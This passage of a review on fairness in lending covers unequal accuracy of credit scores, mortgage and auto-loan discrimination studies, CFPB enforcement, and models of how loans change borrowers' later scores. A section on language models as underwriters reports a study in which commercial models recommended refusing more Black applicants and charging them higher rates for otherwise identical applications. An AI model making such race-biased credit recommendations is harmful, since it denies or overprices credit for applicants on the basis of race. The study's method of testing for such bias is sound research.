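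Caro and colleagues argue that an unreliable score hurts a group in two ways. People whose scores are too high get loans they can't repay, and default can damage them for years or, in places with aggressive debt collection, even lead to jail. Those whose scores are too low lose the loan or pay too much for it, and they tend to be the people most able to repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act promises equal access to "credit-worthy" customers, which the paper takes as support for measuring how well lenders identify them.

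Lenders have a financial reason to predict well, which may be why regulators have paid less attention to accuracy than to approvals. Caro and colleagues think that reason is too weak. A lender loses money on a bad loan, but much of the harm from refusing a good applicant falls on the applicant. Lending to a small group with little data may also be too unprofitable to justify building a better model for it.

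Caro and colleagues want regulators to weigh unequal accuracy alongside unequal approvals, and they acknowledge that narrowing one gap can widen the other. They don't show that unequal accuracy is the larger harm.

*The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) proposes a way to combine the measures. It compares approval rates among all applicants, those who would repay, and those who would default. For groups A and B, these rates are 60 and 60 percent, 81 and 69 percent, and 10 and 40 percent. A lender would have a limited "budget" for gaps in approvals and accuracy together, and the size of that budget would depend on how well its model performs overall. Regulators could run an approval lottery as part of a fair lending examination to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. That would spread the cost of the random trial described earlier, which few lenders would run voluntarily.

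Regulators have asked for accuracy tests at least once. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart a no-action letter, which offers a company some assurance against enforcement. Caro and colleagues note that the letter required Upstart to test its model's predictive accuracy for each group and send the CFPB the results.

### Why a score can be less reliable for some groups

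A thin credit file makes it hard for a lender to tell a good payer from a bad one. Suppose two applicants each have a 5 percent risk of default. One has a long credit history that shows it. The other has one recent account, and the lender can't distinguish this applicant from others with thin files, whose average risk is 15 percent. If the lender's cutoff is 10 percent, it approves the first applicant and refuses the second. If people with thin files averaged 8 percent instead, the lender would approve all of them, including some whose real risk was 20 percent.

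Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the size of this problem in US mortgages. They linked credit bureau records for 50 million anonymous consumers to property records, marketing data and information about lenders. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at their other debts. They counted an applicant as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. More than 90 percent of applicants had some kind of loan on their credit report, so this measure gives a much fuller picture than a lender gets from its own borrowers.

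The score's AUC, a measure of accuracy, was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for people in the bottom quarter of incomes than for everyone else.

The model may be one cause of the difference in accuracy between groups, because developers fit a score mostly to the majority and the law stops them from using race to adjust it. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from the records of about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 credit report variables. They trained a separate model for each group, then tried weighting the groups equally. Neither change meaningfully reduced the difference, even with machine learning.

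The credit files mattered much more. Short histories, few accounts, past defaults and experience with only one kind of loan explained about half the difference. Most of the remaining difference was among people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report missed payments differently for different groups, or that some people's defaults are inherently harder to predict.

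One study simulated a mortgage lender's decisions. The errors in minority applicants' scores were typically 2.2 times as large as those in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the added approvals for minority applicants went to people a well-informed lender would have wanted to lend to.

Blattner and Nelson's study is strong evidence that scores work less well for some groups, and weaker evidence about the effect on approvals. Their simulation leaves out prices and assumes that risk follows a bell curve. They also estimated race from names and addresses and put all minority groups into one category. They inferred a refusal when someone applied but had no new mortgage within three quarters, so an applicant who changed their mind would count as refused.

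The finding implies a limit on what a lender can achieve by searching for a less discriminatory alternative. Dropping inputs or retuning the model can't supply information that isn't in the file, so the lender would need new data, such as rent payments.

### Better predictions can widen the gap

Improving accuracy doesn't necessarily bring approval rates closer together. Suppose 1,500 white and 1,500 Black people apply to a lender whose old model gives everyone a 10 percent risk of default. A new input lets the lender sort applicants accurately into two risk bands.

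| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (5% default) | 1,200 | 800 |
| High risk (20% default) | 300 | 700 |

With a cutoff of 15 percent, the old model approves everyone, for an AIR of 1.00. The new one approves 80 percent of white applicants and 53 percent of Black applicants, for an AIR of 0.67. The default rate among borrowers falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, but the lender now refuses 1,000 people, 800 of whom would have repaid. It refuses 42 percent of Black applicants who would repay and 17 percent of white applicants who would. The new model ranks applicants in both groups more accurately, but it widens the gap on Caro and colleagues' own measure, the approval rate among people who would repay.

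If the cutoff were 8 percent, the old model would refuse everyone. The new model would again have an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, but 800 Black borrowers would have loans that the old model would have refused them. The same ratio can therefore result from a change that takes credit away from a group or from one that gives it credit for the first time.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to compare who would gain if lenders switched from a traditional statistical model to machine learning for predicting default. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than others. Machine learning can change the predictions by capturing more complicated links between finances and default, or by inferring a trait that the lender left out of the model.

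Fuster and colleagues forecast that if lenders had better predictions, approvals would probably rise for every group, but average prices could also rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, interpret these results as a slight narrowing of the gap in refusals. A lender that tested only approvals might therefore record an improvement while the price gap grew. The forecasts are based on the repayment of loans that lenders had already made.

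### What mortgage records show about refusals

Bhutta and colleagues studied confidential federal data on nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, so the ratio of Black to white approval rates was about 0.9, the stricter of the two common pass marks.

Most lenders run applications through automated underwriting systems, such as those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are not allowed to use race or neighborhood. When Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants who had received the same recommendation from these systems, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to about 4. Accounting for credit scores, debts, down payments and other recorded factors reduced it to 2 points. The remaining gap was about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A similar study of the early 1990s found a gap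 of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Even the 2-point gap may overstate unequal treatment. The automated systems recommended Black applicants 1.5 points less often than white applicants with the same recorded finances. Since the systems don't use race, they must have been responding to something missing from the data, such as savings. The most lenient lenders also had almost no unexplained gap. But the gap varied widely between lenders, and at least ten of the 100 largest had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more.

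Bhutta and colleagues measure whether lenders treat people with the same recorded risk differently, not whether the recorded risk is right, and they explicitly leave disparate impact aside. If lenders had simply followed the automated recommendations, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 points. Much of that gap comes through the credit score, which Blattner and Nelson found less reliable for minority applicants.

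Lenders also often set stricter rules than the automated systems do, even though government-backed programs take most of the credit risk. Bhutta and colleagues think some of these extra rules may not be fully justified, and the rules can fall more heavily on minority applicants.

### People who never apply

Bhutta and colleagues also looked for signs that lenders discourage minority customers before they submit a formal application, and found no clear evidence of it. But people may decide not to apply even when no particular lender has discouraged them. In a 2019 federal survey that the paper cites, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to fear being refused.

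Some applicants never finish their applications. The study left out incomplete and withdrawn applications, but it found that minority borrowers who got a mortgage had received worse service on measures such as closing on time. If a lender's staff gave Black applicants less help with their paperwork, more of them would drop out, and an approval ratio based on completed applications wouldn't show it.

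### Borrowers who pay too much

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than white borrowers with equivalent risk, costing them over $450 million a year. They studied mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had guaranteed or the Federal Housing Administration had insured. Lenders bear little of the default risk on these loans, so they have little reason to charge some borrowers more for it.

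Online lenders had price gaps similar to those of other lenders on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller gaps on some of the insured loans. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes an earlier draft, which reported that in-person lenders refused minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. An online lender could therefore have passed an approval test that compared similar applicants and still charged minority borrowers more.

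Both results have weaknesses. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the estimates of refusals didn't account for credit scores. Rates are hard to compare because some borrowers pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate. In their own data for 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan, plus $40 to $80 in upfront fees.

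The evidence of overcharging is stronger for car loans. In *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, Butler, Mayer and Weston (2021) used mortgage records to identify the race of about 79,000 people a year in credit bureau data from 2005 to 2017. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 0.70 percentage points higher than white borrowers with similar credit and income, which cost the average minority borrower $410. Their approval rate was also 1.5 percentage points lower.

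Minority borrowers' repayment record makes unobserved risk an unlikely explanation. Among borrowers with weak credit, minority borrowers were 2.3 points less likely to default than comparable white borrowers, which suggests that lenders had held them to a higher standard. The same applicants were no less likely than others to be approved for credit cards, where software makes most of the decisions. A Chicago Fed article based on CFPB data on millions of car loans also reports strong evidence of discrimination in loans arranged through dealers.

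Butler and colleagues studied only homeowners, who usually have better credit than other borrowers, so they may have understated the problem. They also couldn't see which dealer or lender had handled each loan, and had to infer that an application was approved when a new loan appeared after it.

### Language models as underwriters

A lender might also ask a language model to read an application and recommend a decision. Researchers at Lehigh University gave leading commercial models loan applications that differed only in the applicant's race. According to *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024), the models consistently recommended refusing more Black applicants and charging them higher interest rates.

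This design isolates the effect of race better than any study of real loans can, because the two applications differ only in race. It can't show how a lender would use the recommendations or whether the applicants would have repaid. Developers have also replaced these models several times since 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how current models behave.

A lender can run the same kind of check itself by submitting each application twice with different names or neighborhoods. An approval ratio would be a weaker test here. If the lender's Black applicants had stronger finances than its white applicants, that could offset the model's penalty against Black applicants, and the ratio would look normal.

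### After the loan

Approval also puts the borrower in debt, and whether they repay affects their next application. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) is an influential early version of the model described earlier, in which loans change borrowers' credit scores. If repayment again adds 10 points and default subtracts 50, group A's borrowers from the first example gain an average of 7 points and group B's lose an average of 2, even though the lender's AIR was 1.00.

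With those numbers, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 83 percent. If the lender breaks even at 90 percent, a loan to someone with an 85 percent chance of repaying would on average raise the borrower's score but lose the lender money. With an 80 percent chance, both would lose on average. Either loan would narrow the gap between groups, even though the second would on average harm the borrower.

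The 2018 paper proposes lending to the protected group at the level that raises its average score the most. That means more loans than a profit-maximizing lender would make, and possibly fewer than equal approval rates would require. In the United States, a lender couldn't do this by setting a separate cutoff for each race.

The model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. The paper acknowledges that a refused application can lower a score slightly, though much less than a default. It leaves out the slower harm that Blattner and Nelson describe, in which people without loans don't build the credit records they need to get them.

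*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* extends the model to show that a fairer policy can eventually benefit the lender too, if lending to people at the lender's break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve next time than refusing them would. In that case, a policy that looked costly on old data reduces the lender's losses once borrowers' scores have changed.

The paper also shows how a lender could mistake harm to its borrowers for better decisions. Suppose the lender counts each refusal of someone who would have repaid as an error. If its loans push marginal borrowers into default and lower their scores, fewer of the people it refuses next time would have repaid, so its error rate falls. The paper uses real credit score data but assumes how scores change after each decision.

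Evidence on real borrowers suggests that a lower credit score itself harms them. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* describes research on a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave borrowers with similar risk different scores. A score one standard deviation higher reduced defaults over the following year by 76 percent, so a default that lowers someone's score may make another default more likely. The research covers the first year of the pandemic, and the effect could be smaller in ordinary times. The research also doesn't follow people whom a lender approved in order to pass a fairness test.

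Whether extra approvals help or hurt borrowers also depends on whom the lender had been refusing. If car lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, as Butler and colleagues' default figures suggest, the applicants they would have approved next were probably good risks. If a lender instead approves applicants almost at random to raise a low ratio, those applicants are more likely to resemble group B's defaulters.

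### Has testing changed what lenders do?

The closest thing to a before-and-after experiment is in car lending. In March 2013 the CFPB warned lenders that it would hold them responsible for discriminatory dealer markups, and in December it announced the Ally settlement. Butler and colleagues found that the extra interest minority borrowers paid fell from 0.84 percentage points in 2011–2013 to 0.35 in 2014–2017.

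Two details suggest that the CFPB's pressure caused the drop. The gap had shown no clear trend before 2013, and it fell mainly in counties where nonbank lenders, the policy's main targets, made the most car loans. If lenders had needed the extra interest to cover risk, minority borrowers' access to credit might have shrunk, but it didn't. The approval gap went from 1.8 to 1.2 points, a change that chance could explain.

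The staff report of the House Financial Services Committee claimed that the CFPB knew other factors were causing the gaps it had found and refused to control for them. That objection has less force against Butler and colleagues, who controlled for credit scores, income and loan size and took race from mortgage records instead of estimating it from names. *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (2022), a later version of their paper, describes the 60 percent drop more cautiously, as a drop in "unexplained racial differences in interest rates".

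The study shows that federal pressure can reduce overcharging, but it provides little evidence about fairness tests on scoring models because dealers, not software, set the markups. It also can't separate the effect of Ally's required quarterly tests from the effect of other lenders' fear of similar enforcement. Its data end in 2017, before the policy stopped in 2018, so it can't show whether the gap returned. That would be worth checking now, since the law firm Goodwin Procter counted only one CFPB enforcement action in auto lending in 2025.

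In mortgages, the unexplained gap in refusals for Black applicants fell from about 8 percentage points in the early 1990s to 2 in 2018 and 2019. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair lending laws, but automated underwriting also spread during those years, and their comparison can't separate the two effects. They think stronger enforcement would do little to narrow the overall gap that remains, because most of it comes from differences in recorded risk. They also warn that discrimination could become more common if enforcement weakened. The settlement study described earlier, which found that mortgage lenders refused fewer Black applicants after a case, comes closer to showing cause and effect, but it measures the effect of being caught rather than of passing a test.

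None of these studies isolates the effect of a fairness control on a scoring model. A researcher would need data on approvals, prices and repayments by race from similar lenders that began testing at different times. Lenders keep most of that information private, and outside mortgages they don't have reliable data on race.

Testing may also harm borrowers. Caro and colleagues report that some lenders hesitate to adopt more predictive models because a wider measured gap could attract regulators' attention. In the example with 3,000 applicants and a cutoff of 8 percent, a lender that rejected the new model because its AIR was 0.67 would keep the old one and make no loans.
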